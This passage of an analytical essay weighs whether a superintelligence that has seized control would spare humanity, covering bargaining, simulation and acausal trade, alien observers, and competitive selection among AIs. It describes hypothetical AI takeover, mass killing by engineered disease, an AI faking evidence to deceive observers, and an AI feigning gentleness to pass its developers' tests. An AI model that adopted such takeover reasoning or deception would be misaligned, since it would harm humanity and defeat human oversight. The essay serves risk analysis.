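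The damage from a war could later become very small. A superintelligence might kill most people with an engineered disease that left every factory intact. If war would destroy only a thousandth of what it wanted, humans could demand at most a thousandth in a deal. A thousandth of the world's land is about the area of Bangladesh, one of the most crowded countries, where roughly 170 million people live. At the same density, housing all eight billion people would take nearly 5 per cent of the land. So a deal could be better than war for both sides and still leave no room for 98 per cent of humanity.

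The terms could be even worse. *comparative advantage and ai* gives the example of an AI that offers humans a painless death if they don't fight back. A side with no leverage might gain from accepting such a deal.

The two sides might also fail to agree. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* explains that even very intelligent agents can end up in a conflict they both regret, because each has to choose a strategy before it knows everything about the other. Suppose humans say they will destroy the power grid if the AI attacks, and the AI thinks they are probably bluffing. Attacking may be its best choice given what it knows, even if the threat turns out to be real. Humans might also misjudge the AI, since it couldn't demonstrate a secret weapon without giving them time to prepare for it.

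A deal could be harder to keep than to make, because the AI loses less by breaking its word as it grows stronger. Humans could insist on keeping a way to punish it, such as control of the factories that make its chips, but the AI would have a strong reason to build its own factories. Once it had them, the deal would probably last only if the AI valued keeping promises as an end in itself.

Some people expect humans and AIs to live side by side without any agreement, as many species do. Farmers look after honeybees because bees pollinate crops, but the bees' safety depends on nobody building a cheaper pollinator. Humans could do jellyfish a great deal of harm but mostly avoid them, because people rarely want the water they live in for anything else. Orangutans, however, live in forests where people want to grow palm oil, and farmers who clear the trees destroy the orangutans' homes without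 needing to hate them.

### Humans as a source of information

A superintelligence might want to study humans. Earth has the only known life, and humans are the only species known to have built a technological civilisation. An AI that expected to meet other civilisations might want to understand the one example it had. It couldn't rerun four billion years of evolution, so if it destroyed the result too early, it might lose information it later needed.

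This is a good reason to make careful records first. At two bits per letter of DNA, the full genomes of eight billion people come to about 10²⁰ bits, which would fit into a grain of rice at Drexler's storage density. Brains hold far more information, but by Moravec's estimate the AI could store everyone and their surroundings in less than two cubic metres. It could even make the records while taking things apart, scanning a forest or a brain layer by layer as it went.

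Records of what people are like now don't show what they would do next. To learn that, the AI would need living people or accurate simulations of them, but it wouldn't need many. An opinion poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people is usually accurate to within about three percentage points, and a poll of 100,000 to within about 0.3. Reducing the error further takes much larger samples, so the AI could answer most questions almost as well with a few million people as with eight billion.

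An AI that kept humans in order to study them might not treat them well. People who study mice decide what the mice eat and when they die, and an AI might similarly cause a famine to learn how humans behave in one.

Humans might survive a little longer if a superintelligence wanted to study living things. Scientists have named only a small share of the world's species, and many of the interactions between them are unknown, so an AI might leave forests and reefs alone while it surveyed them. But a superintelligence could survey them quickly, and it would stop when another year of study was worth less to it than another year of using their material for something else.

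### Aliens who might be watching

A singleton has no rivals on Earth, but if other civilisations are spreading through the universe, it could eventually meet one at least as strong as itself. That civilisation would want to know whether it could trust the singleton, and might ask what happened to the species that built it.

Suppose the AI sees a one-in-a-million chance that it will someday meet a civilisation that would take 1 per cent of its resources if it had killed its makers. Killing them would then carry an expected loss of one part in 100 million of its resources. Greenblatt estimates that preserving the Earth would take less than a billionth of those resources, so the AI would expect to keep more by sparing humans, even if no such civilisation exists.

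The most serious problem is that the AI can also imagine aliens who admire ruthlessness, who fear that humans would build a rival, or who would reward it for something unrelated, such as covering Mars in gold statues. Guesswork can't reliably estimate a one-in-a-million chance, and the AI can't guard against every possibility. The possibility of aliens helps humans only if the AI has reason to think that aliens who want it to spare its makers are more common or more powerful than aliens who want the opposite.

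A superintelligence has a self-interested reason to keep humans, because AIs built by other species might be hostile to it if it killed its makers. Every species that builds a superintelligence presumably wants to survive doing so, and some may succeed in building one that shares their values. Those species might also recognise themselves in humanity's position. By contrast, it is hard to think of a reason why many species would come to care about gold statues.

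It is less clear that sparing humans would impress aliens. If it takes only a billionth of an AI's resources, a ruthless AI could do it as easily as a trustworthy one. Aliens might learn more by inspecting the AI's mind, if they could, but the AI might refuse because they may also learn how to attack it. They could observe living humans without learning such secrets. But the AI could alter people so that they always seemed happy, or fake evidence of their happiness. It could also store brain scans and recreate people from them when visitors came into view.

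An AI might keep those scans anyway, in case it could sell them to aliens who felt sorry for humanity. The buyers could run the people as software or build them new bodies. People who think an upload or a copy is the same person would count this as a kind of survival, but it would not preserve the living Earth.

### Simulations and bargains at a distance

The AI might also suspect that someone is running it in a simulation to see how it behaves when it thinks it has won. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) traces this idea to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson on SL4, an online forum. The idea also appears in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture".

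In one version, humans decide that if alignment succeeds, they will later simulate many AIs that believe they have taken over the world. Whenever one of these AIs spares its simulated humans, the real humans give it something it wants, such as paperclips in the real universe. An AI that has actually taken over then has to consider whether it might be simulated.

Suppose the reward is a millionth of the universe, and sparing humans in reality would use up a billionth. The AI gains on average if it thinks the chance that it is in such a simulation is more than about one in a thousand. As a kind of insurance, the humans who provide the reward would give up a little in the future where alignment succeeds so that people survive in the one where it fails. Because resources have diminishing returns, most people would probably think this worthwhile.

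A bargain like this is sometimes called acausal trade, because the two sides never meet or communicate. Each predicts what the other would do and acts accordingly. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. If an AI plays against an exact copy of itself, the copy will make the same decision it does, so it should cooperate. Some theories of rational choice, known as logical decision theories, recommend this reasoning even when the players are far apart.

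Matolcsi wrote his post partly in reply to Soares, who had argued that decision theory won't save humanity. Soares agrees that an AI might use a decision theory that leads it to cooperate in some cases, but he thinks people mistake this cooperation for friendliness. A paperclip maximiser cooperates with its copy because that gets it more paperclips. It would betray a rock with "cooperate" painted on it, because the rock does the same thing whatever the maximiser chooses.

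Humans resemble the rock if they build an AI without knowing whether it would give them anything in return. Suppose they think there is a 50 per cent chance that it would give them half the universe, and they accept those odds and switch it on. They would also have switched on an AI that looked the same but would keep everything, so the AI gains nothing by sharing. For sharing to benefit the AI, humans would have to understand its mind well enough to switch it on only if it would keep its promise. Soares thinks that people who could do that could probably build a friendly AI instead.

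This is a strong reply to the hope that an AI would repay its makers out of gratitude or good game theory. It is weaker against rewards for simulated AIs, because the humans who give those rewards can watch what each simulated AI does. One of Soares's other objections to such rewards is that he expects a superintelligence to be able to tell when it is in the real world, for example because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation its makers could run. An AI could test this by solving problems that require enormous computation. The test would be less useful against simulators with a galaxy's resources, who might be able to give it the right answers.

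He also objects to threats. If humans promised to punish simulated AIs that killed people, a consistent agent might refuse to give in, since agents that give in to threats invite more of them. Rewards avoid this problem, but the AI would also have to consider who else is offering rewards and for what. Other simulators might reward it for making gold statues or preserving some other species. The simulators with the most resources could also create more flourishing people in their own world than they could save by giving the same resources to a paperclip maximiser.

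The last point matters less if the people offering the trade care about particular humans. Someone who wants these eight billion people to live can't achieve that by creating eight billion others. Critics of Soares also point out that much of his argument is about getting half the universe, while survival would require only a tiny fraction of it. An AI might refuse to give up half of everything but still agree to leave one planet alone in exchange for a generous return.

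Greenblatt's estimate of a 75 per cent chance that others would compensate an AI for keeping humans alive depends on bargains like these. Such bargains are possible even if the AI doesn't care about humans, provided that someone else does and can both compensate the AI and predict well enough what it would do. That party would also have to specify what it wanted. If it asked only for humanity's survival, the AI could meet the request by storing scans of everyone's brains, and still use the planet for other purposes.

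## Whether competition would eliminate preferences for humans and their goods

An AI might have a good reason to keep humans and still lose the power to act on it. Suppose many superintelligences share the Solar System and none can control the others. One leaves a wheat field to the people who farm it and buys bowls from a potter. Its neighbour covers a similar field with solar panels and buys factories instead of bowls. The neighbour grows slightly faster every year, and after enough years it owns nearly everything. According to the objection from competition, any AI whose preference for humans or their goods slows its growth would be outgrown in the same way, so in the long run it would hardly matter how many AIs started out with such a preference.

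### Bostrom's hobbyists

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, gave an early version of this argument. He wrote about uploaded human minds, but the reasoning applies equally to AIs. In his first scenario, uploads copy themselves and outsource parts of their thinking. An upload that does its accounts once a month doesn't need to know arithmetic if it can rent an arithmetic module. It might later rent its command of language, and eventually the part that makes decisions about its life. Some uploads would prefer to keep doing these things themselves, which Bostrom compares to knitting one's own cardigans, but he expects more efficient uploads to outcompete them. The result could be a rich and complex economy with no conscious beings in it. He allows that modules might work best when grouped into something like a human mind, but sees no strong reason to count on this.

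In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but no longer enjoy themselves. Humour, dancing, games and friendship were useful to our ancestors, but they may be useless in a future economy. The fittest workers might be those who do repetitive work without a break to make tiny improvements in some measure of output.

Bostrom explains why competition hasn't already eliminated human preferences that don't help people reproduce. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and few men do. Human desires evolved in conditions that no longer exist, and because children take many years to grow up, selection has had little time to correct those desires. Software, by contrast, can copy itself in moments. If a population of uploads doubled every few days, no economy could grow as fast, and average income would fall until it barely covered the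 upkeep of another copy. An AI with that income would have nothing left to spend on human-made goods such as bowls.

Bostrom says that replacing biological people with machines would not in itself be a catastrophe, as long as the machines were conscious and their lives went well. He also distinguishes two ways the hobbyists could lose the competition. They might lose their resources and die out, or they might keep what they have while everyone else grows around them. He considers both disastrous, because either way the winners use up galaxies that could have held better lives. For standard humans the difference is enormous, because in the second case they could live on Earth with a shrinking share of the universe's wealth, provided someone stopped the winners from taking the planet.

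### Art and play as signals

Animals and people do many apparently useless things that survived fierce competition. A common explanation is that waste can be a signal. Only a healthy peacock can sustain a huge tail, so peahens can use the tail to judge his health, which they can't easily observe directly. Dances, jokes and expensive clothes may work in a similar way.

A superintelligence could use human-made goods to show that it has resources to spare. For example, it could employ ten thousand potters even though a machine could make better bowls for a fraction of the price. A preference for human-made goods would then help it compete by impressing partners and discouraging attackers.

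Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. First, much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, which software does not need to reproduce. Second, advanced agents may be able to prove their worth using fewer resources. Banks already trust account statements more than Rolex watches as evidence of wealth, and an AI could let an auditor inspect its factories. Third, many costly signals have no value in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs, on the northwest coast of North America, competed for prestige by publicly destroying much of their wealth. An AI could similarly display its wealth by destroying a few asteroids, which would not require human-made goods such as pottery.

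### Moloch and the conditions for natural selection

Alexander (2014) made the general worry famous in *Meditations on Moloch*. He uses "Moloch", the name of a biblical god to whom parents sacrificed their children, for competition that makes everyone sacrifice what they care about. His central principle, quoted in *Notes From Moloch*, is that whenever competitors can gain an edge by giving up some other value, those who give it up prosper and the rest must follow or disappear. Suppose ten AIs each keep a forest. One clears its forest to build factories and pulls ahead, so the others clear theirs. All ten end up in the same relative positions as before, without their forests.

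Alexander names four things that have held this process back: spare resources, physical limits on what competitors can sacrifice, the need to please customers, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken several of them. A superintelligence could overcome many of the physical limits, and if its customers were other AIs, it could please them without pleasing any humans.

One reply, *Earth a status report*, objects that Alexander offers no empirical or theoretical proof that competition will force our descendants to give up everything they value. This criticism is fair, because his examples show which way competition pushes but give little evidence of how strongly.

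The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks tried to put the argument on a firmer footing in 2023. He relies on three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin, which Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, set out in detail:

1. Individuals differ from one another.
2. Some of the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce.
3. Offspring resemble their parents in those respects.

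Hendrycks argues that AIs will meet all three conditions for natural selection. Companies will use many different systems, some will do better than others, and developers will copy the successful ones. He imagines one company telling its AI never to break the law and another telling its AI not to get caught breaking the law. The second AI can do everything the first can, and it will sometimes profit from the extra options. An AI that refuses to harm people is at a similar disadvantage. Because software can go through a vast number of generations in one human lifetime, Hendrycks expects selection to work far faster on AIs than on animals. He concludes that the most influential AIs will tend to be selfish, meaning that they spread at the expense of others, whatever they feel or intend.

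The three conditions imply that selection will happen, but not how long a particular trait will last, because they hold whether the trait lowers fitness by a trillionth or by half.

### How quickly a preference would disappear

Take two AIs of equal size that earn the same return, *r*, on whatever they invest. The rival reinvests all its income. The other AI spends a share *s* of its income on humans or human-made goods and reinvests the rest, so it grows at the rate (1 − *s*)*r*. By the time the rival has grown by a factor of *G*, the other has grown by a factor of *G*¹⁻ˢ. Dividing one by the other gives its relative size:

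*G*¹⁻ˢ / *G* = *G*⁻ˢ

Everything then depends on how much growth lies ahead. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts, and Ord's figure for all the galaxies within reach is 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. An economy of today's size could therefore expand its power supply by a factor of about 2 × 10³³. The table also gives the results for 10⁵⁰, in case better technology gets far more out of each watt:

| Share of income spent | Relative size after growth of 2 × 10³³ | Relative size after growth of 10⁵⁰ |
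|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1 part in 2,100 | 1 part in 100,000 |
| 1 per cent | 46 per cent | 32 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 93 per cent | 89 per cent |
| One billionth | smaller by 1 part in 13 million | smaller by 1 part in 9 million |

An AI that always spent a tenth of its income on handmade goods would become insignificant. One that spent a hundredth would still be a major power when growth ended, and one that spent a billionth would be practically the same size as its rival. The objection that competition would eliminate such preferences is therefore strong for expensive tastes but very weak for slight concern.

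Some preferences also take a fixed amount of resources instead of a fixed share. An AI that spares one planet need not spare ten planets when it becomes ten times richer. If the preference takes an amount *c* each year, the AI's capital *K* grows by *rK* − *c* a year, which gives

*K* = *c*/*r* + (*K*₀ − *c*/*r*)*e*ʳᵗ,

where *K*₀ is its starting capital. The rival has *K*₀*e*ʳᵗ. As both grow, the ratio between them settles at 1 − *s*, where *s* is now the share of income that the preference took at the start. An AI that gives up a fixed amount equal to a tenth of its initial income ends up at 90 per cent of its rival's size, however long they both grow. It loses the early investments and everything that would have grown out of them, but the later payments are too small to matter.

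### Where the calculation fails

For an AI still confined to Earth, sparing the living planet can raise *s* to nearly one, and a rival that spared nothing would gain a large lead over it.

A habitat would be much less of a handicap. If turning electricity into food is one per cent efficient, feeding eight billion people takes about 80 trillion watts, or 0.04 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI whose industry already used all that sunlight could supply that power and end up smaller than its rival by only the same percentage. But an AI whose industry was no bigger than today's couldn't feed everyone this way. It would have to leave people their farms while it grew, which is when competition would put it under the most pressure to take them.

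The calculation also assumes that a slightly smaller AI gets slightly less, but in a race it may get nothing. If two AIs send probes to the same galaxy at the same speed, and the first to arrive can keep the other out, the AI that launches a month earlier gets the whole galaxy. An AI that waited a month to get humans to safety could lose every galaxy that both wanted. The two might instead agree to divide the galaxies before launching, but only if each could trust the other to keep the agreement.

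War can also magnify small differences. In a model of battle by the engineer Frederick Lanchester, each side's losses are proportional to the number of enemy units still firing. If 100 units fight 99 equally good ones to the end, the larger side destroys the smaller and has about 14 units left. A one per cent disadvantage therefore leads to total defeat, but with a disadvantage of one part in a billion, luck would decide the battle.

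According to Bostrom, alliances in a war among advanced agents would probably include both agents with tastes that consume resources and agents without such tastes. If agents could inspect each other's minds and commit permanently to an alliance, some of those with such tastes might join the winning side early, because they could help it fight, and be safe from then on. Humans would be safe only if one of the winners had insisted on protecting them.

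Another problem has nothing to do with growth. An AI can buy bowls on its own, but it can't spare the Earth on its own if nine others want the planet. Their factories could overheat the atmosphere, or their solar collectors could block the sunlight, even if it left its own fields to human farmers. Bostrom describes this general difficulty as a public goods problem. Suppose a thousand AIs each value human survival at a tenth of the resources needed to protect humanity. Together they value it at a hundred times those resources, but none of them will provide the full amount alone, and each would prefer to leave it to the others. Humans could therefore die out even if nearly every AI wanted them to live and selection had not eliminated any AI's concern for them.

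### Expanding first and spending later

An AI can wait until the competition is over to act on its preferences. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, points out that someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people will expand as fast as her rival first and make people happy later, because if she started by making a few people happy, the rival would take everything else.

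Christiano thinks evolution has seemed to favour selfishness because animals can't make long-term plans. They have urges to eat, mate and fight, and no idea what their descendants will be doing in a thousand years. People can plan further ahead, but their children don't reliably share their values. If AIs could make long-term plans and pass on their goals intact, he expects selection would no longer distinguish between most goals and would favour patience instead. Patient investors end up with more of the wealth, and people who care what governments will look like in a century use their influence to shape that rather than to win this year's victories.

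The researcher Carl Shulman applied this reasoning to space. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations, one that wants to turn star systems into happy lives and one that only wants to spread. A probe already needs a large store of information, including star maps and construction plans, so an instruction to start creating happy lives later might increase the store by only a billionth. Since the probe also has to carry fuel and machinery, the instruction might slow it by only a trillionth. Over ten billion light years, it would fall a hundredth of a light year behind and arrive about four days late. Collisions with dust and variations in the distance between stars would matter far more. The expansion of space puts distant galaxies out of reach, so the race would end long before this handicap became decisive, as it eventually would if the reachable universe were infinite.

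The two civilisations would look almost identical during such a race. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith calls values "locust-like" if they care only about growing and consuming resources as fast as possible, and considers competition with them the hardest version of the problem. A patient AI competes with such values by behaving the same way until there is nothing left to race for. Selection therefore acts on AIs' behaviour and can leave their ultimate goals almost unchanged.

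An AI's preference for humans could therefore survive competition even if existing humans did not. An AI that values handmade bowls could wait a billion years for its next one, but a potter could not live that long. The fastest strategy for an AI that wants humans in its future would be to scan everyone, use the Earth for industry, and create people again when the race was over. The AI would keep its values but kill the standard humans it started with. To keep them alive throughout, it would have to provide food and shelter in the early years, when diverting resources would set it back most.

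The strategy also relies on the AI being able to stop competing safely. If a galaxy's owner could never defend it without spending everything on weapons, it would never have resources left for bowls. Distance should help the defenders, since an attacker has to carry its forces across space while they can draw on a whole galaxy. And if defence took 99 per cent of a galaxy's resources, the remaining one per cent would still be equivalent to a billion stars or so. A commenter on Christiano's essay suggests that AIs that plan far ahead and never change their goals may be less efficient than other designs, in which case they would lose before they could spend resources on what they value.

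### What markets select for

The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved a more exact version of the claim about patience. They studied traders who each maximise expected utility and value the future less than the present. Under certain conditions, which traders keep their wealth in the long run depends only on how patient they are and how accurate their beliefs are.

Suppose one trader values next year at 96 per cent of this year and another values it at 95 per cent. If both have logarithmic utility, the first trader's spending rises by about one per cent a year relative to the second's. After 500 years, the ratio of the first trader's spending to the second's has grown almost 190-fold.

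Beliefs work in a similar way. Suppose a bookmaker pays double on the winning side of a fair coin. A trader who knows the coin is fair bets half her money on each side and always gets back what she staked. Another trader thinks heads has a 60 per cent chance, so he bets 60 per cent of his money on heads and 40 per cent on tails. His wealth rises by a fifth when the coin lands heads and falls by a fifth when it lands tails. After one head and one tail, he has 96 per cent of his original money, and after fifty of each he has 13 per cent.

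The theorem does not depend on what traders do with the things they buy. An AI that spends its income on handmade bowls will last as long as one that spends the same amount on paperclips, provided they are equally patient and well informed. But an AI that spares humans only because it wrongly expects aliens to reward it will lose wealth in the market because of that mistake.

However, these results depend on demanding conditions. They can fail if traders can't bet on or insure against every possible event. The total size of the economy also has to stay within fixed limits. Finally, the model assumes that everyone respects property and that nobody can copy themselves, whereas AIs might steal from each other and make copies of themselves.

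The limit on growth matters here because growth affects how AIs with diminishing returns spend, and these AIs are the most likely to act on a slight concern for humans. Such an AI expects to be richer later, when each extra unit of resources will be worth less to it, so it has a reason to spend more now. An AI with linear utility has no such reason and can save everything. Growth therefore tends to favour AIs with linear utility, which are the kind that would take the Earth.

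Risk has the opposite effect. In the opening example of agents A and B, A gave up a guaranteed half of all resources for a 60 per cent chance of getting everything. An AI that kept risking all its resources at those odds would have about one chance in 27,000 of surviving twenty rounds, while B, which refused the gamble, would survive. A could avoid ruin by splitting its resources among many independent gambles, but some gambles, such as starting a war for the Solar System, can't be split.

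### Breeding and running wild

In the selection described so far, no one chooses the winners. Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that AI development is more like animal breeding. People have bred dogs for gentleness and obedience for thousands of years. Dogs vary, pass on their traits and reproduce at different rates, so they meet all three of Lewontin's conditions, yet the result is the opposite of selfishness because breeders remove dogs that bite. Similarly, GPT-5 came from developers deciding what to build next and what to discard, not from GPT-4 copying itself in the wild.

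AI development differs from natural evolution in other ways. Companies borrow each other's improvements, so AI systems don't descend in separate lineages. A new design can differ greatly from earlier ones, while most genetic changes are small. Most importantly, engineers can often predict what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich conclude that even ruthless competition between companies need not produce selfish machines.

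Boudry and Friederich don't claim that a domesticated AI is a safe one. Some breeders want aggressive dogs, and armies may want aggressive AIs. A cunning AI might also pretend to be gentle to pass its breeders' tests. They answer that an AI with a selfish reason to deceive its breeders must already be selfish, so the deception can't explain how selection made it selfish. This answers Hendrycks well, but it doesn't help people whose AI has become selfish for some other reason.

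They also agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AIs went feral, meaning that the AIs copied themselves and competed for resources without human control. Once alignment has failed and AIs have taken over, humans no longer control the breeding, but the AIs may well do so. A superintelligence that designs its own successors and cares slightly about humans could breed that concern into them as deliberately as people bred gentleness into dogs. Competition with rivals would limit how much of its income it could spend on this concern, but by the earlier calculation it could easily spend a billionth.

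### Whether competition could make AIs kind

In his December 2025 talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Millidge (2026) goes further and argues that competition can create good values. Humans evolved through billions of years of merciless competition, and they are capable of love, friendship and fairness. Millidge thinks they have these traits because groups that cooperate defeat individuals who don't. On his account, affection holds a group together, anger leads people to punish cheats, and societies have developed these feelings into ideals such as justice and duty.

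He also doubts that competition makes all competitors alike. Plankton compete fiercely for light in open water, where conditions hardly vary, yet there are many species of them. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it. A world of competing AIs might be diverse for the same reason. A preference for humans could survive in such a world, but diversity wouldn't protect any particular preference.

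According to Millidge, cooperative values evolve only under certain conditions. Many AIs of similar strength might meet most of them in their dealings with one another. Humans who had lost all their power would do much worse:

| Condition | Why it matters | Whether powerless humans would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can resist any one member | No, because even all humans together would be too weak |
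| Gains from working together | Both sides do better than they would apart | Only while human work is worth more than the land and energy it takes |
| A need to prevent cheating | Many human values exist to stop it | AIs may need to stop each other from cheating, but humans couldn't punish an AI |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Only if other AIs cared how their partners treated humans |
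| Good communication | Large groups need it to coordinate | Poorly, since AIs could exchange thoughts directly and humans have to talk |
| Limited computing power | Agents follow rules such as "don't steal" because they can't work out every case | No, if an AI could easily tell when it was safe to break the rule |

Reputation offers humans the most hope. An AI of middling strength might expect newer AIs to overtake it and so favour a general rule against robbing the weak. If the rule covered every thinking being, it would protect humans too. But AIs could just as well limit the rule to other AIs, as people have mostly limited their rules against killing to other people.

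Readers of the talk made similar objections. One reader could imagine machines with trust, reputation and coalitions, but saw no good reason to think these would include humans. Another distinguished between valuing friendship for its own sake and being friendly because it is usually useful. He dropped his childhood habit of asking his parents to drive him places almost as soon as it stopped being useful, and an AI that was kind to humans out of habit could drop its kindness as easily. Millidge replied that competition can produce goodness and did so in human evolution, but he agreed that the cooperation it produces among AIs doesn't have to involve humans. He would like people to connect their brains to computers so that they could take part, which might save humanity but would change humans a great deal.

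### Ending the competition

Bostrom argues that only a singleton could keep selection under control. A single country that taxed efficient but joyless agents to support happier ones would become less productive, and other countries would overtake it. A singleton would have no competitors, so it could ban some kinds of agent, subsidise others, or simply enforce property rights. It could reserve the Earth for humans in the same way. Alexander hopes to escape Moloch through a similar entity, a "Gardener" that optimises for human values and can hold competition in check.

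When a singleton formed would matter a great deal. If its members had grown only a thousandfold by then, an AI that had always spent a tenth of its income on humans would still be half the size of a rival that had spent nothing, and so would have considerable influence over the rules. After growth by a factor of 10³³, almost nobody would need its consent. A singleton would also protect humans only if it valued them, and one that emerged from a long and desperate race might have no members left who did.

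Values could also become fixed without a singleton if each AI could pass on its goal without error. Digital copying makes this look easy. Suppose each bit has a one in a billion chance of going wrong, and an AI keeps three copies and goes with the majority. The chance that at least two copies of a bit fail, making the result wrong, is about three in a billion billion. Bostrom agrees that advanced agents could practically eliminate copying errors. He worries more about agents learning, adding new abilities or combining their modules in new ways, because an exact copy of a goal may lead to different behaviour in a different mind.

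### Why values and competition may never separate

This worry leads to the best reply to the argument from patience. Expanding first and spending later works only if an AI can be sure that its successors will still want the same things. Checking this takes time, and an AI that doesn't care what its successors want can skip the check.

Suppose a reckless AI adopts every promising new design at once and doubles in size every ten months, while a careful one inspects each design first and takes eleven months to double. By the time the reckless AI has grown by a factor of 2 × 10³³, the careful one is about a thousandth of its size. The careful AI has fallen behind almost as much as if it had spent nine per cent of its income on bowls, even though it spent only a billionth on humans. In this case, selection acts against having any fixed purpose.

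If the careful AI stops its inspections to keep pace, it may lose its concern by accident. Growth of that size takes about 110 doublings. If the AI is redesigned once per doubling, with a one per cent chance each time of losing the concern, about a third of lineages would still have it at the end. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a preference can disappear even if it puts nobody at a disadvantage.

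A successful AI can't be completely reckless about its successors, because if they had nothing in common with it, they wouldn't inherit its recklessness either. Selection should therefore favour some intermediate degree of stability. Checking successors' goals might also become quick if an AI can read their minds, which a parent or a king can't do. And a single purpose such as making paperclips needs as much protection from change as a concern for humans does. If goals keep drifting, a pure paperclip maximiser is unlikely to win, and the AIs in charge might have a changing mixture of motives.

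Drift is still more dangerous for humans than for the motives themselves. A lineage could lose its interest in humans and regain it a hundred redesigns later. But by then it might have dismantled the Earth, and it could bring people back only if an earlier generation had made records of them.
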